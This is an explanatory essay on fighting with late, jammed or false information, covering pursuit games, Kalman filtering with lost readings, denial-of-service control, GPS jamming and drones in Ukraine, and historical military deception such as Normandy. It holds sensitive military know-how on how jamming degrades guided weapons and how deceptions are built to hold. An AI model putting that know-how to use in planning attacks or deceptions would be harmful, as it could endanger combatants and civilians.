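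Washburn also looked for the best turning rate for a ship that always moves at top speed and reverses direction at random moments. When the bomb destroys half of the stretch the ship could reach, the captain should turn about 2.3 times, on average, while the bomb falls. The bombardier then hits about two-thirds of the time. He would hit only half the time if the captain could make the ship equally likely to be anywhere within reach.

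Old observations are useful because they expose habits. Washburn's 2020 paper measures this in a related game, in which a sender produces an endless string of ones and zeros and a guard chooses a moment. The sender wins if the next two symbols are a one and then a zero. If the guard can't watch, the sender can alternate ones and zeros from a random start and win half the time. A guard who watches would notice the alternation and choose a moment just before a zero, so the sender has to toss a coin for every symbol and wins a quarter of the time. If the winning pattern is a one followed by a longer run of zeros, watching cuts the sender's chances by a larger factor, which approaches 2.7 as the run gets longer.

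### Force in place of fresh information

A bombardier with two bombs can cover the two likeliest places. Against a captain who follows the 0.618 rule, he hits with probability 0.382 + 0.382, or 0.764. Washburn finds that if the captain expects two bombs, his best rule of this kind is to flip a fair coin, which lowers the hit probability to 0.75. A third bomb covers the remaining place, so the bombardier hits whatever the captain does.

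The bombardier can make up for late information by dropping more bombs, but he needs many more when the ship has more room to move. On the honeycomb, he needs seven bombs to be certain of a hit with a lag of two. In open water, the ship can be anywhere in a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the lag. Doubling the lag quadruples the circle's area, so he needs four times as many bombs to cover it.

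Missile designers can compensate for late information with either better prediction or a bigger explosion. Mudrik and Oshman (2026), in *Comprehensive Approach to Directly Addressing Estimation Delays in Stochastic Guidance*, simulated an interceptor chasing a target that makes one sharp turn. The interceptor's sensor takes 100 readings a second, but they are noisy, so the guidance software needs several to distinguish a real turn from an error. Until then, it steers by an estimate that was correct only before the turn. Information can therefore be late even when the data arrive promptly, if interpreting them takes time.

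Mudrik and Oshman compared three guidance methods over 6,000 simulated engagements each. They asked how large the warhead's lethal radius would have to be for a 95% chance of a kill:

| How the guidance method treats the delay | Lethal radius needed |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | 15.7 m |
| Assumes a constant delay | 10.4 m |
| Estimates the delay during the flight | 8.5 m |

The interceptor saves a great deal of explosive by keeping track of how out of date its information is, because a sphere with a radius of 15.7 m has more than six times the volume of one with a radius of 8.5 m. The third method missed by more than the other two when the target turned too early to do much good, but it did better against well-timed turns, which are the ones a competent opponent would choose.

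### What the game leaves out

The bombardier's sightings are late but always true. A sighting two moves old still confines the ship to three places, so even a random guess among them hits a third of the time. If a decoy instead leads him to believe that the ship is ten places away from its real position, every place he considers is empty and his chance of a hit is zero. The low numbers for long lags therefore don't measure the harm that falsification can do, which may be much greater.

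The game also ends after one bomb. Suppose the bombardier had five and dropped each one after the previous one had landed. If the captain kept following the 0.618 rule, each bomb would hit with a probability of at most 0.382, but the ship would be guaranteed only about a 9% chance (0.618^5) of surviving all five. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a good chance on any single attempt. He would also learn from repeated attacks whether the captain randomizes or has fallen into habits.

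In the model, the bombardier can only watch and wait. A real one could fake an attack to see which way the ship turns, or lay mines on one side to limit the captain's choices. Mines would work even against a captain who strictly follows the coin. The bombardier would learn nothing from a feint against that captain, who doesn't respond to what the bomber does. But few captains would ignore an aircraft diving at them, and a captain who reacts can reveal more than his past course does.

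Other assumptions favor the bombardier, especially that he can wait indefinitely. A real bomber runs low on fuel, and a captain who knows roughly when it must leave has some idea of when the bomb will fall. In 1971, Washburn listed limited endurance and unreliable observations among the open questions. In *On solution of some multistage game with a lag*, Morozov (2017) proposed a method for solving the version in which the bomber must attack by a deadline.

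### Pursuit with delayed information

*Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which attackers try to reach a target area while faster defenders, who see them late, try to catch them first. The delay works like a head start for the attacker. In the solution for one attacker and one defender, both move in a straight line at top speed and neither randomizes. An opponent trying to reach a place is easier to predict than one that, like the battleship, only has to avoid the bomb.

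In the formula for the area the attacker can safely reach, a delay effectively shortens the defender's capture range by the distance he could travel during that delay. For example, a defender who moves at 30 meters per second and sees the attacker half a second late loses 15 meters of range. If he can catch anything within 15 meters, he protects the same area as an equally fast defender who has instant information but has to touch the attacker.

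Greater speed doesn't always make up for the delay. An attacker moving at 20 meters per second covers 10 meters in that half second. A defender whose reach is only 5 meters may get to where he sees the attacker and then follow 10 meters behind forever. Zhao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the defender's reach is longer than the distance the attacker covers during the delay.

*Efficient Communication for Pursuit-Evasion Games with Asymmetric Information* (2023) studies a pursuer who relies on a remote sensor and wants to contact it as seldom as possible. He can manage with occasional readings, and their timing is somewhat flexible. If he knows the longest a reading can be delayed, and that delay fits within the flexibility, he can request each reading early enough for it to arrive in time. But if he goes too long without one, the evader can gain without limit.

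## What happens when an opponent cuts off the observations?

An agent that receives no observations has to continue in open loop, and how much this hurts its performance depends on how uncorrected errors change over time. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a number a and adds a new disturbance with a typical size of 1.

If a is less than 1, errors shrink by themselves, and engineers call the system stable. For example, if somebody briefly opens a window in a room whose heater is stuck at a constant setting, the room cools and then slowly returns to its old temperature without a thermostat. If a is greater than 1, errors grow by themselves and the system is unstable. A broom balanced on a palm falls faster the further it leans, so a person who shuts his eyes soon drops it. For the drifting boat, a equals 1, because the water carries the boat no faster when it is already off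 course.

| a | Typical error after 10 steps without readings | After 30 steps | After 30 steps if an opponent chooses the disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 9.2 | 358 | 1,182 |

In the last column, the opponent pushes by 1 in the same direction at every step. He can't move the stable system more than 5 from its target, even if the blackout lasts a thousand steps. An error of 5 may still be too large for delicate work, and a blackout also hides outside changes, such as a moved target. But the opponent gains almost nothing by prolonging the blackout. In the unstable system, each extra step of blackout does more damage than the one before.

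### Readings lost at random

Wireless networks often lose readings by accident. In 2004, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues worked out in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* how many losses an unstable system can tolerate. They used the Kalman filter, the standard method for combining a prediction with noisy readings. The filter corrects its estimate whenever a reading arrives; otherwise it carries the old estimate forward and its uncertainty grows.

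The uncertainty here is the variance, the average squared error. Each missing reading multiplies it by a² and adds a little for the new disturbance. In the simplest case, a reading that arrives brings it back down to about the sensor's own error. If each reading arrives with probability p, independently of the others, then k readings in a row go missing with probability (1 − p)^k, and the variance grows by a factor of a^(2k). Multiplying the two gives (1 − p)a², raised to the power k, as the weight of such a gap in the average. Longer gaps matter less and less only if (1 − p)a² is below 1, which means

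p > 1 − 1/a².

For a = 1.2, the threshold is about 0.31, so the average stays bounded even if the network loses two-thirds of the readings. For a = 2, three-quarters of them have to arrive.

The change at the threshold is abrupt. With a = 1.2 and p = 0.4, a gap of ten readings has a weight of 0.23 and a gap of twenty only 0.05. With p = 0.3, the weights are 1.08 and 1.17, and they keep rising as the gap lengthens. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a growth factor of 1.25, for which the threshold is 0.36. The estimation error grew dramatically at an arrival probability of 0.3 but not at 0.4. A filter below the threshold may still work well for long stretches, because the damage comes from rare long gaps.

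The formula is exact if only one part of the system is unstable or if each reading reveals the system's whole state. In other cases it gives a minimum. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) computes the exact threshold for a much wider class of systems. The 2004 analysis also treats a very late reading as lost. The bombardier's situation was less harsh, because an old sighting still narrowed down where the ship could be.

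### When an opponent picks the gaps

Long gaps are rare when losses are independent, but a jammer can produce one at will. Suppose a is 1.2 and thirty of a hundred readings go missing. An isolated loss multiplies the error by 1.2 before the next reading corrects it, while thirty losses in a row multiply it by 1.2 to the power of 30, or about 237. In both cases 70% of the readings arrive, more than twice the threshold for random losses. If each reading independently had a 30% chance of being lost, any given run of thirty would be lost about once in five quadrillion tries.

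*Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2015) does not model the attack as random, since an attacker has no reason to follow a random pattern. The attacker can block observations whenever he wants and change his plan as he goes. The paper limits only how much of the time he blocks them and how often he starts a new interruption, both on average, with some allowance for bursts.

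The limit on duration comes from comparing two rates. Errors shrink at some rate r while feedback gets through and grow at some rate g while it is blocked. Over a long period, they shrink overall if the blocked share of the time is below r/(r + g). For example, if errors grow four times as fast as they shrink, feedback has to get through more than 80% of the time for errors to shrink overall.

That isn't enough by itself, because the controller sends and receives data only at intervals. A jammer who switches on for a thousandth of a second at each transmission blocks all the data while staying silent nearly all the time. Even after an interruption ends, the machine gets no new command until the next transmission. De Persis and Tesi divide this wait by the average time between interruptions, add the result to the blocked share of time, and require the sum to stay below r/(r + g). The controller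 can shorten the wait by attempting transmissions more often once it detects an interruption.

Their guarantee assumes that the designer knows the system's equations, that these are linear, and that the controller receives the complete state, not just partial measurements. It also assumes that any reading that arrives is true. Blocking cuts the sensor and command links together, and the machine meanwhile keeps applying the last command it received. De Persis and Tesi (2016) later removed the restriction to linear systems in *Networked control of nonlinear systems under Denial-of-Service*.

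The guaranteed limits on how much blocking a system can tolerate are low. In a numerical example with an unstable system, they were about 3% of the time with one controller and about 10% with another. In a simulation, the second controller kept the system stable despite blocking about 42% of the time. De Persis and Tesi acknowledge that their formula is conservative. But the simulated jammer switched on and off at random, and a jammer that timed its blocking well might do the same harm with far less of it.

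"Stable" also means only that the error stays within some bound, and in this result the bound grows exponentially with the allowance for bursts. An aircraft that swings 300 m off its path and then returns counts as stable, even if the swing is wide enough to hit a hillside 200 m away.

The limits on the jammer matter most because, according to *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (2016), the problem has no solution if the jamming is unlimited. De Persis and Tesi justify the limits on practical grounds, because filters and radio techniques that spread a signal over many frequencies make some jamming attempts fail. In a war, the limits depend on how many transmitters the enemy can build, power and protect, and no data sheet lists those numbers.

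### Satellite jamming in Ukraine

Signals from navigation satellites are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily drown them out. Russia has used such jamming heavily against the weapons that Western countries gave Ukraine.

The best-known example is Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers by GPS. Its hit rate fell from above 50% in early 2023 to below 10% some months later, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained in 2024. In *Too Critical to Fail*, his testimony to the US Congress, Patt (2024) described a steeper fall, from 70% to 6% after six weeks. He credited the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank.

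The drop in effectiveness seems certain to have been large, but its exact size is unclear because Ukrainian gunners fired far fewer shells late in the period and didn't see where many of them landed. Jamming may not explain the whole drop. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that don't rely on GPS, and the reason is unclear.

Other weapons did better. JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, arrived in February 2023. Within weeks the bombs were missing by 20 m to more than a kilometer. The Americans sent improved kits in May, and the Russians stepped up their countermeasures over the summer. The hit rate reached its low in July, but it was above 60% for much of the year. The GBU-39, a small glide bomb, hit nearly 90% of the time. The Ukrainian assessments attribute this to its small size, which makes it hard to detect and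 shoot down, so the figure is weak evidence of resistance to jamming.

Jamming can also endanger people far from the fighting. In *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn attribute a recent explosion in a Romanian port to a Ukrainian sea drone that electronic warfare had sent off course.

### Needing less feedback

The oldest remedy is inertial navigation, in which a weapon measures its own acceleration and rotation and calculates its position from them. A jammer can't interfere with this because it uses no outside signal. But Excalibur already had an inertial unit, which the shell combined with GPS to land within 10 m of its target, according to the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E (2014).

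Inertial navigation is a refined form of dead reckoning, and its errors build up over time. If the unit overstates acceleration by a constant 0.01 meters per second squared, the position error is half that amount times the square of the elapsed time, or half a meter after ten seconds, 18 meters after a minute and 1.8 kilometers after ten minutes. Inertial navigation therefore works well for a weapon that loses satellite signals just before impact, but badly if the loss comes early in a long flight.

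Jamming can make rockets from HIMARS, an American launcher, miss by 15 m or more. A Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that when the target is a pontoon bridge, a deviation of 10 m puts the rocket in the water.

An attacker can also accept the miss and cover a wider area. In January 2024, Ukraine's command asked for the M26, an old unguided rocket that scatters small bombs. Like the bombardier with extra bombs, an attacker who does this uses more ammunition. The inertial unit and the M26 both make it matter less that the attacker doesn't know where the weapon is, but neither gives him new information about its position.

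### Getting the signal back

Russia responded to Ukrainian jamming of its own glide bombs with better antennas. The Kometa antenna has several elements and combines their signals so that anything coming from the jammer's direction cancels out. More elements let it cancel more jammers at once. According to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026), the antenna went from four elements to eight in 2024 and twelve in 2025, and sixteen-element versions are now in mass production.

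Journalists at the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua estimated the effect by counting craters in satellite images, assuming that bombs landing in open fields had mostly missed. In June 2025, one heavily bombed area had 704 craters, 285 of them outside the fields. That was 1.3 times the roughly 218 expected if the bombs had fallen at random. In another area, the ratio ranged from nearly 2 to 3.5 between May and July 2026.

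The improvement is probably real, but the ratios make the method look more precise than it is. The journalists didn't know what the bombs were aimed at. The landscape also limits the ratio, which could not have exceeded 3.2 in the 2025 area even if every bomb had landed outside the fields. Accuracy fell slightly between May and July, which the journalists took as a sign that Ukrainian jamming was catching up.

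Destroying the jammer also restores the signal. Ukrainian crews have sent drones against known jammers before firing HIMARS, sometimes successfully. Horowitz and colleagues write that by 2026, strikes on Russian radar and electronic warfare sites were also depriving the Russians of information.

Small attack drones have a different weak point, the radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands back. On some of these drones, both armies now replace that link with a fiber-optic cable that unwinds from a spool and is immune to radio jamming. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones fly 50 km on fiber optic cable*, a Ukrainian manufacturer says its drones have struck targets up to 50 km away.

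Many fail on the way. UAS Vision's *Accuracy Comparison of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones* gives estimates from Oleksii Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker VYRIY:

| Drones | Distance | Share that reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | up to 15 km | 10–30% |
| Ukrainian, with 10 km spools | up to 10 km | up to 50% |
| Russian | up to 20 km | 80% |

The Russian figure comes from intercepted radio messages, so it depends on what Russian units told one another. If it is roughly right, jamming can't explain the difference, because both sides' cables are immune to it. Poor equipment is a likelier cause. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), Ukrainian troops complain of badly made spools and quality that varies from batch to batch. UNITED24 Media notes that fiber-optic drones are also slower and more sensitive to weather. An opponent can still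 cut the link physically. Euromaidan Press (2025) describes how other drones sever the cables by flying across them, which is why most ground robots with a fiber link carry a backup radio.

### Drones that see for themselves

A weapon can also get observations without satellites or radio. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile compares the ground below with a stored map. Some attack drones use a camera and a small computer to recognize and follow a target. A human typically picks the target, and a guidance module such as Ukraine's TFL-1 can finish the attack if jamming cuts the radio link.

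CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by a Washington research institute, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Crews could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The drones could lock on from about 1 km away on average, up from 300 m.

These numbers come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with officials and manufacturers who have reason to be enthusiastic. A drone also counted as successful if it landed within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. Few drones had the technology at the time. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones of all kinds.

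Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026. Some Russian drones and cruise missiles now navigate without satellites, and some designs find, select and attack targets without an operator. They run on cheap computers, one of which costs about $100.

Onboard recognition restores feedback to the drone, which can then track the target and correct its course until impact with less need for a link to its operator. But if jamming cuts the link, the operator still gets no feedback. He can't call off the attack when a civilian car drives up, and he needs another drone to find out what the first one hit. Antennas, fiber-optic cables and strikes on jammers also restore the operator's feedback, or at least the weapon's ability to determine its position.

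An opponent who can no longer blind the drone with a radio transmitter can still obstruct or fool its camera with smoke, camouflage or a decoy. CSIS reports that recognition software can identify some decoys that fool people, provided its developers keep retraining it on new images from the front.

### Feedback for the designers

No remedy lasts long. Patt said that a new weapon in Ukraine is at its most effective for about two weeks, and that a radio lasts about three months before the army has to reprogram or replace it. He reported that Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones achieved about 50% efficiency, while units that waited for a company to make the changes struggled to reach 20%. Speed may not explain the whole difference, because better units may also be more likely to have programmers. Alongside the feedback loop that steers each weapon, there is a slower one in which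 people see that a weapon misses, work out why, and change the next one.

An opponent can also cut off the observations that loop depends on. Ukraine's estimates for Excalibur became unreliable partly because many of the later shells landed unobserved. One battalion commander learned that HIMARS rockets were missing a Russian position near Bakhmut only because he had flown a drone through fog to watch.

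Russia has the same need in its attacks on Kyiv. Kryzhanivska cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who says Russia sends AI-guided jet drones in daylight partly to calibrate their guidance, and learns where they hit from videos that residents post online. Ukraine can jam the drones' radios and satellite receivers, but to deny Russia this feedback it would have to stop people from posting the videos.

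## How do deceivers make a false picture hold?

Deceivers, like jammers, seldom stop every true observation. In *Stratagem* (1969), Barton Whaley collected cases of surprise and deception in war from 1914 to 1968 and found some more or less specific warning of the attack in every one, though most of the attacks still came as a surprise. Unlike the crew of the spoofed yacht, a general usually has several sources, such as scouts, aerial photographs, prisoners and intercepted messages, so a deceiver has to make him believe a false picture that some of the general's own reports contradict.

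### Why true reports fail to correct a false belief

Richards Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, used experimental psychology to explain why a false picture holds. People form an impression quickly and then interpret new evidence to fit it. Intelligence analysts are especially prone to this because they start work on a problem when the evidence is vaguest, and later reports reach them in small pieces. Before the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, American analysts hastily compared each day's reports with those of the day before instead of systematically reviewing everything they had.

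Suppose an officer is 90% sure that the enemy will attack at A and not at B. He then receives a series of independent, honest reports, each twice as likely if the target is B. One such report should lower his confidence in A to 82%, so he is right not to change his mind. Four should lower it to 36%, and seven to about 7%. But if he judges each report separately and dismisses it as too weak to matter, he goes back to 90% every time, however many reports he reads.

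A deceiver can also make true reports useless by making them look planted. If the officer thinks the enemy would produce the same report whether the target was A or B, the report gives him no reason to change what he already believed about the target.

Beliefs can persist even after the evidence for them is discredited. In one experiment that Heuer describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and psychologists gave them fictitious scores. The psychologists later admitted that the scores were made up, but the participants went on thinking of themselves as good or bad at the task. British intelligence had the same problem during the Second World War when it tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, so that the Germans would trust the others more. However blatantly the man behaved, the Germans refused to believe that he had changed sides.

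More observations may not correct a false picture. According to Heuer, extra information generally makes analysts more confident without making them more accurate, because they fit it into the picture they already have. In Boyd's terms, an agent with a false orientation can become surer of its mistake each time it observes and replans.

### Ambiguity deception and misleading deception

*Deception Maxims* (1980), a CIA-sponsored report, describes two kinds of deception, a distinction it credits to Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) in *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*. Ambiguity deception makes the target less certain which possibility is true, while misleading deception makes the target more certain of a particular falsehood.

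The US Army's *FM 90-2*, a manual on battlefield deception that draws on the CIA report, illustrates ambiguity with a game. An attacker chooses a site, and the defender can guard only one. If two sites are plausible and the defender has to guess, the attacker's target is unguarded half the time. If the attacker can make a third site look plausible, his target is unguarded two-thirds of the time, even if he never intended to attack the third site. With n plausible sites, the chance is (n − 1)/n.

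Each extra site helps less than the one before. The third adds 17 percentage points, while the tenth adds only one. Too many threats can also reveal the real target. When the Allies planned to invade Sicily in 1943, they considered faking threats to so many other places that Sicily would have been almost the only one left out. They dropped several, partly because the Germans might have noticed that Sicily was missing.

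Misleading deception can gain more than ambiguity, since a defender who fully believes the lie always leaves the real site open, but it is also riskier. Suppose there are two sites and the defender believes the lie with probability q. If he sees through it, he knows where the attack is coming, so the attacker succeeds with probability q. Plain ambiguity leaves the defender guessing between the two sites and succeeds half the time, so the lie is better only if q is above one half. Whaley recommended a third plausible site as insurance. A defender who sees through the main lie must then still guess between two sites, which raises the attacker's chance of success to q + (1 − q)/2. For q = 0.6, that is 80% instead of 60%.

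If the defender ignores every report and tosses a coin between the two sites, he guards the right one half the time. No lie can make him do worse, because misleading deception only hurts a defender who acts on his reports. But he also loses whatever he could have gained from the true reports, and he is still open to ambiguity deception if he includes the attacker's invented sites in his draw. To guard every site instead, he needs several times the attacker's strength.

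### Feeding what the target already believes

The first maxim in *Deception Maxims* is that it is easier to strengthen a target's belief than to change it. The standard example is the Allied invasion of Normandy on June 6, 1944. Hitler and almost all his senior military advisers expected the Allies to land in the Pas de Calais, further up the coast. The Allies knew this from Ultra, the British operation that decrypted German messages, and built their deception around that expectation. At first they threatened many places, which was mostly ambiguity deception. Toward the end they concentrated on making the Germans sure that the landing would be in the Pas de Calais.

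Whaley describes the plans as nested. *Bodyguard* concealed the Allies' overall strategy, *Fortitude I* the general plan for crossing the Channel, and *Fortitude II* the operation in Normandy. The Germans could therefore have discovered one secret without discovering the next.

By June 13, the German command could see how large the force in Normandy was, yet Hitler apparently still expected an attack in the Pas de Calais. The landing didn't contradict the belief that a second army was coming, so he could accept the landing as real and still misjudge what it meant.

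Sometimes a deceiver must change the target's mind. In that case, Heuer advises starting with strong, obvious evidence and quickly following it with more. If the deceiver starts with small clues and only later supplies the information that explains them, the target may have overlooked or forgotten the clues by then.

### Conditioning and false alarms

A deceiver can also teach the target to ignore a warning sign. In February 1942, three large German warships in the French port of Brest had to pass British radar stations to get home through the Channel. Jamming the radar only on the day of the voyage would have raised the alarm, so the Germans jammed it at the same time every day until the operators blamed the interference on the atmosphere. The operators knew they were missing observations but had come to think of this as normal, and on February 12 the ships got away.

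The British used a similar method in August 1943 when they bombed Peenemünde, where Germany was developing rockets. For some time, small groups of Mosquito aircraft had flown the same route to bomb Berlin. On the night of the raid, eight Mosquitoes flew it again, and 203 German fighters went to defend Berlin. The British lost 40 of the 597 bombers they sent to Peenemünde. According to one postwar German account, the British might otherwise have lost another 160.

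Years of honesty can have the same effect. *Deception*, a paper by Davis and Grabo for a 1972 seminar of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes how the Soviet Union had long announced its major military exercises in Europe, and some exercise had always followed. In the summer of 1968 it announced more of them as cover for the forces gathering to invade Czechoslovakia, and many American analysts believed the announcements. Even after the invasion, some reviews discussed these exercises as though they had taken place. Davis and Grabo conclude that a deceiver can't lie all the time, because a lie works only if the target has some reason to believe the source.

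False alarms work in the opposite way, by making a good source look unreliable. In Whaley's collection, attackers achieved surprise in 17 of the 20 operations that followed at least one false alarm (85%), and in 85 of the 143 that didn't (59%). The false-alarm group is small, but the mechanism is plausible.

An attacker who postpones an attack can deceive the defender without meaning to. In at least five of the 17 cases, some of these alarms had been correct when the source sent them, and the attacker then delayed. Hitler put off his invasion of France many times, and spies who had accurately reported the earlier dates, among them the German colonel Hans Oster, lost credibility just before they sent the right one. Whaley found that roughly half of the operations he studied missed their planned date, usually because of bad weather or poor administration.

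### Several channels and good timing

Deception is harder when the target has more sources of information, and easier when the deceiver controls more of them. In early 1942, a German operation named *Elephantiasis* used false radio traffic to make a thinly held sector southwest of Moscow look strong. The Soviets promptly attacked it with a superior force. They may have seen through the trick, since nothing except the radio traffic supported it. Or the trick may have convinced them without producing the action the Germans wanted, because they decided they could beat the larger force.

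Soviet radio deceptions usually failed because the Germans compared the messages with air reconnaissance and agents' reports, which showed no sign of the units the messages described. The Soviets also tried the trick about once every two weeks, so the Germans had plenty of practice in spotting it.

Deceivers benefit from controlling several channels because people trust reports that agree. Heuer notes that people are more confident in a conclusion drawn from a few consistent reports than in one drawn from many that partly conflict. Clausewitz had observed the same of inexperienced officers. Five agreeing reports are strong evidence if they come from independent channels, but they are no better evidence than a single report if one opponent wrote them all.

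A false picture also needs to last only until it is too late for the target to respond. *Deception Maxims* advises deceivers to leave the activities that would reveal the true plan until the last possible moment. If a defender needs two days to move his reserves and learns the truth one day before the attack, he has learned it too late. The longer his information lag, the earlier the deceiver can be found out without giving him time to respond.

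### Whaley's figures

*Deception Maxims* used an enlarged version of Whaley's collection, covering 232 engagements from 1914 to 1973. In 131 of them, the records showed that the attacker had used deception and whether it fitted what the target already believed. Surprise followed in 123 of these 131 cases (94%). The rate was 96% (106 of 110) when the deception fitted the target's existing beliefs and 81% (17 of 21) when it did not.

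This agrees with the advice to reinforce what the target already believes, but each group contains only four failures. If two of the 21 deceptions that went against the target's beliefs had turned out differently, the success rate for that group would have been 71% or 90% instead of 81%.

In Whaley's original tables, attackers achieved surprise in 74 of 84 operations with deception (88%) and in 30 of 83 without it (36%), or about 2.4 times as often with deception. The editor's introduction to Davis and Grabo's paper quotes Whaley as saying that deception planning makes the chances of surprise eight times better. That can't be right if "chances" means probabilities, because eight times 36% is more than 100%.

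He also compared casualties, a figure that includes prisoners. On average, the defender lost 14.5 men for each one the attacker lost when there was surprise, and 1.7 when there was none. A few mass surrenders account for much of the difference. They count heavily because Whaley averaged the ratios of the individual battles. Two battles with ratios of 1 and 99, for example, have an average of 50, which describes neither of them. Without the most extreme tenth of the cases, the averages fall to 5.3 and 1.1. Whaley then divided the remaining cases by whether the attacker had used deception:

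| Type of operation | Cases | Defender's losses for each attacker lost |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise with deception | 59 | 6.3 |
| Surprise without deception | 20 | 2.0 |
| Deception without surprise | 5 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 40 | 1.1 |

### Why the figures can't show how often deception works

Whaley put a strategic operation on his main list only if he knew that it had involved surprise or deception. He then added 47 selected examples of smaller operations with surprise or deception, and 53 operations with neither for comparison. The 36% rate of surprise without deception therefore depends on how many comparison cases he chose. With 500 of them instead of 53, the rate would have been 6%.

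He also searched unevenly for deception. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he explains that whenever a source reported surprise, he looked closely for even faint hints of deception. He had less reason to search so hard when the defender was ready and waiting, as usually happens when a deception fails. He also treated very unequal casualties as a clue to surprise or deception. To the extent that he found cases this way, the link between surprise and unequal casualties in his data is a result of how he searched.

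Some failed deceptions leave hardly any trace. In 1943, British commandos carried out a series of small raids, code-named *Forfar*, that were meant to look like preparations for an invasion of France. The Germans apparently never noticed, so a historian who used only German records wouldn't know to count *Forfar* as a failure.

Suppose armies attempted 200 deceptions and half of them worked. If historians recorded 95 of the 100 successes but only 10 of the 100 failures, a researcher would find 105 deceptions and a success rate of 90%. A real rate below half could produce the same 90% if historians had missed a larger share of the failures. Whaley's data show that deception often accompanied surprise, and the individual cases show how it can cause surprise. But the 94% figure can't be used as the odds that the next commander's deception will work.

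Another weakness of the casualty figures is that a commander who takes the trouble to plan a deception may also have better intelligence and better-trained troops. These would reduce his losses even if the enemy ignored the deception.

Collections of famous cases seem to exaggerate how common deception is, a bias that random sampling partly avoids. Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* examined 40 randomly chosen historical battles and found deception in 30 to 53% of military operations, where earlier estimates had exceeded 80%. The study measured how often commanders use deception, not how often it succeeds.

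### The deceiver also needs feedback

A deceiver tries to influence the target's beliefs but can't see them directly, so he needs feedback to know whether the target has noticed the story, believed it and acted on it. Ultra gave the Allies unusually good feedback before Normandy, but they still misread some of it.

Part of their plan was to fake a threat to Norway to keep German troops there and away from France. The decrypted messages showed no major troop movement out of Norway up to and beyond the day of the invasion, and the deceivers in London took this as proof of success. The US Army manual calls that assessment completely wrong. Hitler kept the troops in Norway because he considered it his "zone of destiny", and he would have kept them there without the deception.

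Whaley's figures for German divisions in Norway and Denmark fit this explanation. Germany had 13 there in June 1941, 16 in January 1944, 18 on the day of the Normandy landings and still 17 in January 1945. It had kept a large force there for years before the deception, and most of that force remained long after the Allies had landed elsewhere.

The Allies' observation was accurate and reached them in time, but it was useless because they would have seen the same thing whether or not the deception had worked. A German order explaining why the troops had to stay would have been better evidence. So would a sudden reinforcement just after the Allies planted a new story, especially if they had chosen the date at random.

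The mistake did the Allies no harm this time, because the troops stayed where the Allies wanted them. It could have harmed them if they had relied on the same method elsewhere. The Germans could also have exploited it, because a target who sees through a deception can pretend to believe it.

Skill at deceiving others gives little protection against being deceived. Whaley considered the British the masters of deception in the Second World War, yet Hitler kept them worrying about an invasion of England for more than a year after he had given up the plan.

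### Deceptions that failed

In the spring of 1941, Germany tried to hide its preparations to attack the Soviet Union by pretending again that it was about to invade England. Part of the scheme, *Shark*, called for an assault by eight infantry divisions on the southeast coast. The Germans held conspicuous landing exercises and taught soldiers to swim, but they had only five landing barges and ten fishing boats. The Army manual lists the deception as a failure. The attack on the Soviet Union in June still came as a surprise, and Whaley includes it among his cases. A count of surprise attacks can therefore include a successful operation without showing that its deception failed.

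The Allies had an even larger failure with *Cockade* in 1943, a set of fake invasions meant to keep German troops from moving to the Russian front. As part of it, planners scheduled 14 *Forfar* raids and launched eight. One party turned back after sighting a trawler, abandoned a second attempt because of bad weather, and couldn't climb the cliffs on the third. Elsewhere, soldiers training for a fake assault didn't believe the story, and their loose talk may have reached the Germans.

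Two writers blame the failure of the Allies' pretended invasion in 1943 on a telephone call between Roosevelt and Churchill, which the Germans intercepted and which revealed the trick. The manual puts more weight on the story's implausibility. The Germans had many sources on Allied strength, not all of which the Allies could control, and the evidence showed that an invasion that year was unrealistic. *Ironside*, a pretended threat to another part of France in 1944, failed in much the same way, because the Allies could spare only reconnaissance aircraft for it and no ships.

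In these cases, true observations did correct the false picture. The deceivers wanted the target to believe something that already seemed unlikely, and they didn't have the means to stage it. Before the Normandy landings, the Allies had a real invasion force and had to mislead the Germans only about where and when it would land.

### Can analysts learn to detect deception?

Targets can defend themselves by being vigilant, but they may still be too trusting or too suspicious. Heuer reports ten cases from Whaley's research in which detailed plans reached the enemy before an attack. Five sets of plans were forgeries, and the enemy believed all five. The other five were genuine, and the enemy dismissed four of them as forgeries. Only one of the ten judgments was correct, whereas tossing a coin would have got about five right. The sample is small, and historians may prefer to write about spectacular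 mistakes, but the cases still suggest that targets are poor at telling genuine plans from forgeries.

Early in the Second World War, a German aircraft made a forced landing in Belgium, carrying officers who had the plans for attacking Belgium and the Netherlands. The officers tried to burn the papers and failed. The Belgians decided that the plans were a trick because they didn't believe the Germans could be so careless. In North Africa, the British printed a false map that showed rough ground as easy to cross, and left it in an armored car for the Germans to capture. The Germans trusted the map and took the route the British wanted.

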